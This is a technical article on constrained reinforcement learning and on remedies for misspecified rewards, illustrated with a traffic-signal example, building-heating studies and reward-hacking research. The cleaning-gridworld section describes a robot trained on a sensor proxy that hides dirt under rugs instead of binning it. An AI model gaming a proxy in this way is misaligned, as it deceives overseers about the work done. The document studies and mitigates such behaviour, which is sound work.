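The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. When the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, which increases the next policy's penalty for each unit of cost, and when the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

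The table shows four rounds at the junction with a step size of 0.1, assuming each round ends with the best timing for the current multiplier.

| Limit | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ = 0, Extreme | λ = 1.1, Mild | λ = 1.1, Mild | λ = 1.1, Mild |
| 4 | λ = 0, Extreme | λ = 0.8, Mild | λ = 0.5, Strong | λ = 0.5, Strong |
| 8 | λ = 0, Extreme | λ = 0.4, Strong | λ = 0, Extreme | λ = 0.4, Strong |

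Training settles quickly with limits of 1 and 4 but never settles with a limit of 8. The cost averages the required 8 over the rounds, but an engineer who stops after an odd number of rounds gets a controller that always runs Extreme. Smaller steps don't prevent this, because Strong and Extreme score equally only when $\lambda$ is exactly 1/8. At any other value, one of them scores higher.

That 1/8 is the limit's shadow price, the extra vehicle gain the controller could get if the city loosened the limit by one unit. The shadow price is 2/3 for limits between 1 and 4, and 6 for limits between 0 and 1. These two values are the same thresholds that separated the good weights from the bad ones. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of automated driving, treats the best multiplier as a warning sign. It is zero where the limit makes no difference, finite where the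 limit binds, and infinite where no action can meet the limit.

### The average, the day and the single cycle

Under a limit of 8, the controller may choose Strong or Extreme with equal probability each morning and run it all day. Drivers gain 12.5 on average, and the expected pedestrian cost is 8, which meets the limit. But on half the days, every pedestrian bears the full cost of Extreme. A constraint on the expected total doesn't distinguish this policy from one that spreads the cost evenly.

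*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the cost of a single run from the expected cost over runs. A city can limit either one, or the cost of each signal cycle.

| What must stay at or below 8 | Best permitted policy | Vehicle gain | Worst day | Worst cycle | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | Strong on half the days, Extreme on the rest | 12.5 | 12 | 12 | 4.5 |
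| Average within each day | Strong and Extreme in alternate cycles | 12.5 | 8 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Cost of each cycle | Strong | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In this example, the strictest version leaves drivers half a unit worse off and nearly doubles the net value. An average limit still offers some protection. Because costs can't be negative, a limit of 8 allows Extreme in at most two thirds of cycles, and a limit of 1 allows it in at most one twelfth.

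Stricter limits are harder to enforce. To obey a daily limit, a controller needs a state that includes how much of the day's allowance it has used. To obey a limit on every cycle, it has to predict the cost of an action before taking it. A single multiplier is also no longer enough, because the right value at rush hour may be wrong at midnight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a network to supply the multiplier and uses supervised regression to keep it stable.

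The average can hide harm to a group as well as harm on a particular day. The definition in Achiam and colleagues' paper allows any number of costs, so the city could set separate limits for pedestrians and for drivers on the side road, each with its own multiplier.

### Methods from 2017 to 2026

Achiam and colleagues wanted a method that keeps an agent within limits while it is still learning. In their example, a factory robot arm that is free to try anything might injure people nearby. A method that meets the limit only at the end of training would do little to protect those people.

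Constrained policy optimisation changes the policy in small steps. It uses data collected under the current policy to estimate how much a nearby policy would change the reward and the cost. It then picks the nearby policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. A policy counts as nearby if its average KL divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

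The estimates can be wrong, so the new policy may break the limit, but Achiam and colleagues prove how far it can go:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the most that taking one action from the new policy, in any state, changes the expected total cost. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the permitted overshoot is 12.7, which is more than the city's allowance of 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 1,400. The guarantee is therefore weak when the future counts heavily. It also covers only the exact update, which the practical algorithm approximates.

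*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) still describes the method, and *CSPO* (2026) proposes a newer algorithm for essentially the same constrained problem. The multiplier approach is easier to add to existing software. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, common algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) need relatively small code changes to become constrained ones. But the multiplier and the policy can keep changing in response to each other, as they did at the junction with a limit of 8.

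Much recent work tries to reduce these swings. The basic update responds only to accumulated violations. A 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adds terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates the disturbances that affect the cost and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation than the older methods, though only in simulation.

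### When is a limit better than a weight?

If the city knew how much drivers gain from each timing, it could get Mild with either a weight of 1 or a limit of 1. The choice matters when the gains differ from what the city expected. Suppose traffic grows and every vehicle gain doubles. A controller with a weight of 1 moves to Strong, for a net value of 24 − 4 = 20. A controller with a limit of 1 stays at Mild, for a net value of 20 − 1 = 19. The weight does better because it lets the controller respond to the drivers' larger gains.

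The economist Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, analysed this choice for regulators, who can control pollution by taxing it or by capping it. He compared the best price and the best quantity a planner could set before learning what compliance would cost. In terms of the junction, his formula for the advantage of a price is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2\,(g - h)}{2g^2}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures the planner's uncertainty about how much drivers lose when the controller protects pedestrians a little more. As pedestrian cost rises, the vehicle gain from an extra unit of it shrinks at rate $g$, and the harm from an extra unit grows at rate $h$. The formula is an approximation for small uncertainty and smooth curves, so it fits the four timings only loosely.

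In the original example, every unit of pedestrian cost does the same harm, so $h$ is zero and a weight is better than a limit. A limit is better when $h$ is larger than $g$. Weitzman's example of a sharp bend is the point at which pollution makes a river unfit for swimming.

Pedestrians may have such a threshold too. Suppose the first unit of cost still does one unit of harm, but each further unit does ten, because people who have waited too long start walking into traffic. Strong now does 31 units of harm. When vehicle gains double, the weight of 1 still moves the controller to Strong, and the net value falls to 24 − 31 = −7. The limit of 1 keeps the controller at Mild, for a net value of 19. A weight of 5 would also have kept it at Mild, but to choose that weight the engineers would have had to foresee both the threshold and the extra traffic.

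Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it makes a weight and a limit worse by the same amount. It does matter if the harm and the vehicle gain rise together. At rush hour, for example, more drivers may want a green light while more people are waiting at the kerb. If the pedestrians' cost is measured in time and misses the extra danger, a fixed weight on each unit of that cost gives them the least protection at the most dangerous times. Weitzman shows that this kind of correlation favours a limit.

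A weight has another advantage in a city with many junctions. Suppose one junction has the usual vehicle gains and a busier one has double. With a limit of 2.5 at each, both controllers split their time between Mild and Strong, and drivers gain 11 + 22 = 33. With a joint limit of 5, the city can run Mild at the quiet junction and Strong at the busy one, and drivers gain 34 for the same total pedestrian cost. A weight of 1 at both junctions gives the same result without coordination. But in both cases pedestrians at the busy junction bear four of the five units of cost, which separate limits would have prevented.

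The city can use both instruments. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a well-chosen combination can't do worse than either one alone, since each is a special case of it. The table gives net values if each of the first 4 units of pedestrian cost does one unit of harm and each further unit does ten.

| Vehicle gains | Weight of 1 | Limit of 4 | Weight of 1 and limit of 4 |
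|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Mild, 9 | Strong, 8 | Mild, 9 |
| Doubled | Strong, 20 | Strong, 20 | Strong, 20 |
| Ten times as large | Extreme, 46 | Strong, 116 | Strong, 116 |

The weight gives the controller an incentive to reduce the burden on pedestrians even when that burden is well within the limit. When traffic is heavy, the limit stops the controller from exceeding the threshold in exchange for gains elsewhere in the reward.

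### Penalties and limits in heated buildings

*Position* (2025) argues that deep learning researchers should use constraints rather than fixed penalties. Researchers can test this claim directly in building control, where heating uses energy and occupants want to stay within a comfortable range of temperatures. A designer can either apply a weighted penalty to discomfort or set a limit on it.

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) changed only that treatment. They used a simulated competition in which one controller has to run buildings it has never seen. The score gives comfort a weight of 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each. In their first experiment, the controller used a model of each building to calculate the cheapest action at every step, rather than learning a policy. The table shows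 its average loss per step in thousandths, so lower is better.

| Treatment of discomfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A very large penalty gives the same result as the limit. In the junction example, suppose a company pays a fine for each unit of pedestrian cost above a limit of 1. Moving from Mild to Strong earns it 2 and puts it 3 units over, so it will obey the limit only if the fine exceeds the shadow price of 2/3 per unit. Raising the fine beyond that doesn't change its choice.

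The hard limit did not require tuning a weight. A designer with only the training scenarios would have picked the weight of 10,000, which did slightly better there than the limit. On the unseen buildings, that weight did 3.9 per cent worse than the limit overall and 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix. The shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate, so a weight that exceeds it in one place may fall short in another.

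The penalty does better than the limit when comfort is worth less than the energy needed to provide it. Chen and colleagues estimated this threshold, the shadow price, at about 0.15 on the scale of the score, a quarter of comfort's actual weight. They then rescored the same runs with lower weights on comfort. At a weight of 0.006, the best penalty beat the limit by 28 per cent, because the runs under the limit still used energy for comfort that now added little to the score.

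A second experiment used PPO to train policies. One version had a fixed penalty, and another had a multiplier that rose while discomfort exceeded a limit. A third replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the room comfortable. This table also gives values in thousandths, and the loss includes discomfort.

| Treatment | Loss after 400,000 steps | Loss after 3 million steps | Discomfort after 3 million steps |
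|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 49.9 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Multiplier | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Corrected actions | 43.7 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

Correcting the actions kept people comfortable from the start, but energy use rose late in training for reasons the researchers could not establish. With the fixed penalty, the policy never learned to keep rooms comfortable, although the penalty's weight was four times the estimated shadow price and should have been enough in theory. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward shared by all the rooms made each room's discomfort hard to learn from, and that the rising multiplier amplified the signal.

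The multipler had the lowest final loss, but it did not reliably keep discomfort below its limit of 0.3 in the table's units. In training, the policy got below that limit only when the simulated building was almost empty. The long runs also had only two repetitions per method. On the competition's hidden buildings, the model-based controller's loss was a third of the best learned policy's.

In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and set the permitted discomfort to zero, a limit that was impossible to meet. The table shows energy use over two weeks in kilowatt-hours per square metre, and discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the comfortable range. SAC and DDPG are two standard learning methods.

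| Treatment | Energy, SAC | Discomfort, SAC | Energy, DDPG | Discomfort, DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| Limit of zero | 2.81 | 7.5 | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

Under the limit, energy use was about 30 per cent higher than with a penalty weight of 2, and discomfort was 43 per cent lower with SAC but only 11 per cent lower with DDPG. Discomfort never reached zero. Some was unavoidable because a simulated fortnight could begin with the house already too cold or too warm, and the house had no cooling. The multiplier could therefore only rise, and in all ten runs it ended at 100, the maximum the researchers had set.

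The limit of zero had in effect become a large penalty whose size depended on the multiplier's maximum. Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a limit above zero would let the multiplier settle, but it would also allow some cost to the people in the house.

### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a case where the omitted cost exactly equals the gap between the proxy and the true reward. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one piece at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and that count is the proxy reward. The true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

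The cost counts each piece the robot covers, plus one if the episode ends while it is still carrying a piece. Every piece that disappears from the sensor's view has reached the bin, gone under a rug or stayed with the robot. So, over any episode,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

A robot trained on the sensor alone covered two pieces and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 points for each unit of cost, and the retrained robot covered none and delivered two of the four pieces. Its proxy gain was 3, so its cost was 1 by the identity. Since it covered nothing, it must still have had a piece when it finished, although the paper says the penalty had eliminated this behaviour.

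The two deliveries can't be credited to the penalty alone. The retrained robot had 800 practice episodes instead of 500. It also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote these demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the robot with no penalty. Separating the effects would require training a robot with the demonstrations and extra practice but no penalty. Osei also tested only one layout.

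Although Osei describes the method as constrained reinforcement learning, the experiment used a fixed penalty, not a limit. The paper does derive a guarantee for a hard limit. If the program blocks further violations once the cost reaches $K$, the true reward in every episode is at least the proxy gain minus $K$. A robot that never moves also meets this bound, because its proxy gain and true reward are both zero. The guarantee therefore limits how far the proxy gain can exceed the true reward, but doesn't ensure that the robot cleans the floor.

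The same reasoning works for any omitted cost of known weight. Since the true return is the proxy return minus $w$ times the cost, a policy that keeps the cost at or below $d$ has

$$J_{\text{true}} \ge J_{\text{proxy}} - w\,d.$$

With a limit of 1 at the junction, the proxy return per cycle is 10. The city needs only an upper bound on the weight to approve the change. If it is confident that the weight is at most 2, it can conclude that the new controller is worth at least 8, twice as much as Present.

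### Does a limit just move the problem?

Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained reinforcement learning shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. Economic theory partly supports them. Weitzman argued that choosing the correct quantity is no easier than choosing the correct price, because a planner needs the same information for both. The city can't know that 1 is the best limit at the junction without knowing the gains, the costs and the correct weight.

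But the city may do well without finding the best limit. Any limit from 0.8 to 4 gives a net value of at least 8, and the net value doesn't jump suddenly between the limits in the table. Weitzman also had the impression that a wrongly chosen price leads to disaster more often than a wrongly chosen quantity. He thought planners who are unsure how sharply the harm rises would often prefer to set a quantity, because doing so avoids very bad mistakes.

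People can also discuss a limit more easily than a weight. Residents may have no opinion on how many units of vehicle gain offset a minute's wait at the kerb, but they can say whether 90 seconds is too long, and they can time the wait to check that the limit is kept. Ninety seconds may still be the wrong limit, since it may reflect the views of whoever came to the meeting. If drivers find that it delays them too much, they will push to raise it at the next meeting.

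The objection is strongest when the cost is missing from the list altogether. A limit on pedestrians' waits doesn't protect cyclists, and it could make things worse for them, because a controller that can no longer take green time from pedestrians is more likely to take it from road users whose waits aren't limited.

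## What can be done when nobody knows which cost was left out?

A city that has never thought about pedestrians can't put a weight or a limit on their waiting time. But it knows how its signals have run until now, and that people have tolerated the results. Some remedies use this kind of knowledge instead of a list of costs. They keep the new policy close to an old one, stop training early, or penalise the policy for changing what other people can do. All of them still require the designer to know something about the true reward, which can be hard to find out.

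### Staying near a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy must improve the true return if it gains enough proxy reward without moving too far from the base policy. Write $\pi$ for the new policy, $\pi_b$ for the base policy, $R$ for the true reward and $\tilde R$ for the proxy. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

$$\frac{J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_b)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-J_{\tilde R}(\pi_b)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})}\right).$$

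The left side is the gain in true return, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy. The first term in the brackets is the same quantity for the proxy. The correlation $r$ between the two rewards, also under the base policy, must be positive. The occupancy measures $\mu$ are scaled to add up to 1, so the returns are averages per step. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far apart the occupancy measures are:

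$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_b}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_b}(s,a)}.$$

It is zero if the policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy does something often that the base policy does rarely. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that does anything the base policy never does.

The proof rescales both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with a variance of $1-r^2$. A policy can raise its proxy score by exploiting the remainder, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further proxy gain must come from the true reward.

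A designer can't maximise the true return directly, but she can maximise the part of the bound that depends on the policy:

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

With the engineers' earlier mix of timings at the junction (50 per cent Present, 40 per cent Mild and 10 per cent Strong), $r$ is 0.96 and $\lambda$ is about 0.94.

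| Policy | Vehicle gain | Penalty | Gain minus penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Always Mild | 10 | 1.15 | 8.85 | 9 |
| Always Strong | 12 | 2.81 | 9.19 | 8 |
| Mild 58%, Strong 42% | 10.84 | 1.19 | 9.65 | 8.58 |
| Always Extreme | 13 | Infinite | None | 1 |

The mixture of Mild and Strong has the highest penalised score. The theorem guarantees that it improves net value by at least 1.9, and the real improvement is 2.2. The controller's reward still ignores pedestrians, and the controller avoids Extreme only because the engineers never used that timing.

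The guarantee covers only the total, so one group can still end up worse off. Pedestrian cost rises from 0.8 per cycle under the base policy to 2.26 under the mixture, but drivers gain more than pedestrians lose. A city that wants no pedestrian to be worse off would need a different remedy.

### Why the states matter as well as the actions

Companies that train language models on human preferences already use a similar penalty. They compare the old and new models' action probabilities, usually by KL divergence. This is much easier to calculate than a difference between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

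In longer tasks, small differences in action can add up. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step looks almost the same action by action, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the states reached would reflect this drift.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can't give a general guarantee. In their example, the policy can leave a good state but never return to it. The true reward favours staying, while the proxy favours leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving at each step. Raising this to 2 per cent barely changes the action probabilities, but it cuts the discounted time in the good state by a third. For any penalty of this kind, however the designer scales it, there is a discount factor at which the worse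 policy still gets the higher penalised score.

They also prefer chi-squared to KL divergence, because KL depends on the logarithm of how much more often the new policy visits a state than the base policy does. If the new policy visits a state 100 times as often, KL uses the logarithm of 100, which is about 4.6, while chi-squared uses 100.

Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly for a large task, so Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), trains a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The network's output is used to estimate how many times more often the new policy visits each state and takes each action. ORPO then lowers the reward where that ratio is high and trains the policy on the adjusted reward.

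### How much of the possible gain it recovered

Training on the proxy alone did great damage in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. The table shows the results when Laidlaw and colleagues penalised distance from the base policy. Each return is the median true return from five training runs with the best penalty of its type. The last column divides the gain from penalising occupancy distance by the gain from training on the true reward.

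| Task | Base policy | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |

Penalising actions worked well in traffic but recovered almost nothing in the pandemic task and left the glucose patient slightly worse off. Penalising occupancy beat the base policy in all three tasks. The small share recovered in the pandemic task makes sense, because the base policy there imitated what governments had done. The best policy the researchers found was very different, so a method that stays near the base policy can't reach it.

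The pandemic figure comes from penalizing KL divergence between the states visited, not from the chi-squared penalty in the theorem. The best chi-squared result was −10.68, which closes 16 per cent of the gap.

A regularised policy can outscore one trained on the true reward. In the small tomato-watering task, the best regularised policy scored 9.17 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54.

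### Who chooses the strength of the penalty?

These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing it this way is "infeasible in practice", because a designer who could measure the true return wouldn't need the proxy. The theorem gives a formula for the strength, but the formula contains $r$, which also depends on the unknown reward.

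Laidlaw and colleagues report the results for every strength they tried, so we can see how much worse the results would be after a wrong guess. The table covers the chi-squared penalty on states and actions, with each strength given as a share of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the largest strength the theorem would ever give.

| Strength | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
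| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 |

In the traffic environment, a quarter of the best strength gave almost no protection. At half the best strength, the median looked fine, but the standard deviation was 30 thousand, so at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong. An engineer who trained only one policy at that strength could have ended up with a bad one.

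A strength of 0.2 beat the base policy in all three tasks, though only barely in the pandemic task. The theorem gives this strength when the correlation is 0.98. A designer might use 0.2 as a rule of thumb, but the evidence is thin because it comes from only three simulators and the value was chosen after seeing the results.

The bottom of the glucose column is more worrying. A designer who knows nothing about $r$ might choose a strength of 1 to be safe. At that strength, an inequality in Laidlaw and colleagues' appendix implies that no policy can have a higher penalised score than the base policy, so exact optimisation would do no harm. The trained policies did considerably worse than the base policy, so the algorithm's approximations must have broken the guarantee.

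### What the base policy hands down

The guarantee compares the new policy with the base policy, so any harm the base policy already does can continue. Suppose the engineers had used Strong in 90 per cent of cycles and Present in the rest. Vehicle gain and net value would then have a correlation of exactly 1, because Strong beats Present on both. The formula would give a penalty strength of zero, so the controller would use Strong in every cycle and pedestrian cost would rise from 3.6 to 4. Mild would be better for the city and far better for pedestrians, but the theorem excludes it because the engineers never tried it.

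If the engineers had alternated between Mild and Strong, the correlation between vehicle gain and net value would be −1, since Strong moves more vehicles but has the lower net value. Vehicle gain would then fail the definition of a proxy, and the theorem wouldn't apply. An engineer who had never thought of pedestrians would have no way of noticing this.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, but the gain their method guarantees never rises above zero. In these environments, the method can prevent reward hacking but can't certify an improvement.

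### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed using the same information more directly than by adding a penalty to the proxy. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible on whichever of these rewards is worst for it.

They solve the opponent's problem exactly. If we rescale the proxy to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and write $\tilde J$ for its return, the worst possible gain in true return is

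$$r\,\tilde J(\pi)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_b})-\tilde J(\pi)^2},$$

in standard deviations of the true reward. The formula resembles the earlier penalty, but it subtracts $\tilde J^2$ from the divergence. Some of the distance from the base policy is needed just to earn more proxy reward, and this version doesn't penalise that part.

With the junction's original base policy, the formula gives Mild in 75 per cent of cycles and Strong in 25 per cent. Net value is 8.75, compared with 8.58 under the earlier penalty. The guaranteed gain and the real gain are both 2.35.

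Liu and colleagues found in simulations that their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. They also found that ORPO's policies still visited some states that the base policy never reached, where the opponent can make the true reward arbitrarily low. ORPO had trained its second network too little to estimate the ratios properly. Longer training reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case results.

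The designer still has to choose the correlation $r$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't use the true reward, but assuming a higher correlation makes the worst case look better for any policy that beats the base policy on the proxy. A designer therefore can't infer the actual correlation from these figures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a principled way to choose $r$.

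They also tested a version for designers who know every quantity the true reward depends on, but not the weights. It gave the best results when the designers did know every quantity. Its performance fell when the true reward included quantities the designers didn't know about, while the general version's performance hardly fell. The general version is therefore safer for a cost that nobody has thought of.

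### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and stop training before the true return can fall. Their rule needs no base policy, but the designer must supply an angle $\theta$ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Suppose training is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. The true reward could point up to $\theta$ further away, at an angle of $\varphi+\theta$ to the path. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true return could be falling. The rule therefore stops training as soon as

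$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|}<\sin(\theta)\,\|M R_{\text{proxy}}\|.$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance. $M R_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy reward without the part that affects every policy equally, and its length is the fastest rate at which the proxy return can rise. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy return rises at less than half that rate.

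If $\theta$ is large enough, the true return never falls along the path. If the proxy gain per unit of distance only shrinks, as it does under steepest ascent, the stopping point is also the best point on the path for the worst true reward within the angle $\theta$.

At the junction, the angle between vehicle gain and net value is 89.4 degrees. A controller that starts from Present and follows steepest ascent gets the following results.

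| Designer's value for θ | Where training stops | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Above 18° | When it no longer uses Present | 4.09 |
| 5.8° to 18° | When it no longer uses Mild | 3.8 |
| Below 5.8° | Extreme | 1 |

A designer who chooses 20 degrees is badly wrong about the angle but still stops at the right place, while one who chooses 5 degrees gets no protection. Even the right answer gains only 0.09 on this path.

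The proxy looks excellent when judged by its correlation under the engineers' usual timings, but nearly useless when judged by the angle, because the angle weights Extreme as heavily as the timings the engineers actually used. Someone who estimates the angle from everyday experience could easily underestimate it by a wide margin.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same artificial environments. When the angle was correct, the true return never fell. But stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as one possible true reward would start to fall, even though most of the others would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. They recommend the rule mainly for cases when the true return must not fall.

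"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" suggests estimating the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward by asking experts to judge the true reward in a sample of situations. If the experts overlook pedestrians, they will instead estimate the angle between the proxy and their own incomplete idea of the goal.

A similar difficulty affects methods that look for disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces the reward wherever value estimates differ or human raters disagree. The paper reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer cases of reward hacking in its tests. The method relies on the reward being badly wrong only where uncertainty is high. If all the raters watch the road and forget the kerb, they will agree with each other, and the method would not correct their shared mistake.

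### Penalising effects on others

Another group of methods tries to stop a system from disturbing its surroundings. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, compares each action with doing nothing. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the system estimates how well it could pursue each of them after the action. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward becomes

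$$R(s,a)-\lambda\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the return the system could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer pursue any goal that needs the vase, so it loses reward.

The future-task method developed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues gives the system extra reward if it could still complete tasks that someone might assign it later. This extra reward excludes tasks that would have become impossible anyway, so the system has no reason to interfere with events it didn't cause.

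Neither method requires any knowledge of other people, which is useful when nobody knows who might be harmed. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that such methods measure only how the system's actions affect its own future abilities. A traffic controller that keeps a crowd waiting for five minutes can still do everything it could do before. Unlike the damage to the vase, the delay is temporary, so neither penalty may count the time the crowd lost.

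In "Be Considerate", Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add other people's expected future welfare to the reward. In the basic version, the system finishes its work in some final state $s'$, and then others act. The final step earns

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the system's own reward. Each value function $V$ gives the return that somebody could expect from a given state onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the right one. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the system's own reward and other people's expected returns. With $\alpha_2=0$, the system ignores everyone else.

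One of their test environments is a small grid world in which workers need a key to enter a factory, and only one key exists. Suppose a robot has finished with the key and loses one point for every step it takes. Putting the key back takes six extra steps. The next worker can expect a return of −10 if the key is in its usual place and −30 if not. Ignoring discounting and with $\alpha_1=1$, the robot puts the key back if $20\alpha_2 > 6$, or $\alpha_2 > 0.3$. If there is only an even chance that another worker will come, $\alpha_2$ must be above 0.6.

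The designer needs only a rough idea of who comes next and what they will want to do. She doesn't have to think of the key or write "put the key back", which is the method's main advantage over listing costs one by one. The method doesn't help if she leaves out the people themselves.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe several variants. One counts only the value function that gives the worst result, to guard against rare disasters. Another gives each person a separate coefficient or considers only whoever would be worst off. A third replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and $V(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the system loses reward for making people worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. If the key was already missing at the start, a robot trained this way gets no extra reward for putting it back.

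The basic version can also give a system an incentive never to finish, because the penalty for other people's poor prospects applies only when the system finishes. The researchers prove that the best policy does finish if future rewards are not discounted, every step has a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish from any state.

A traffic controller never finishes its task, so it needs the version of the method for people who act at the same time as it does. This version adds a share of the other people's expected rewards to the controller's reward at every step. The designer must supply a probability distribution over each person's reward function, and everyone else must follow a fixed policy. If the pedestrians' reward is minus their waiting cost, the result is the vehicle reward minus a weight times that cost. This is the same as the ordinary repair of subtracting the missing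 cost from the reward, and the designer still has to choose the weight.

All of these methods can get into trouble when the task itself requires a change.

| Method | What the designer must know about others | Problem when a change is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Nothing | It penalises any large change in the system's abilities, including useful ones |
| Future tasks | Nothing, but she must list tasks the system may face later | It discourages a change that rules out a later task, even if the present task needs it |
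| Others' expected welfare | What they may want, and how much their welfare counts | It blocks the change if their weighted losses exceed the task's reward |
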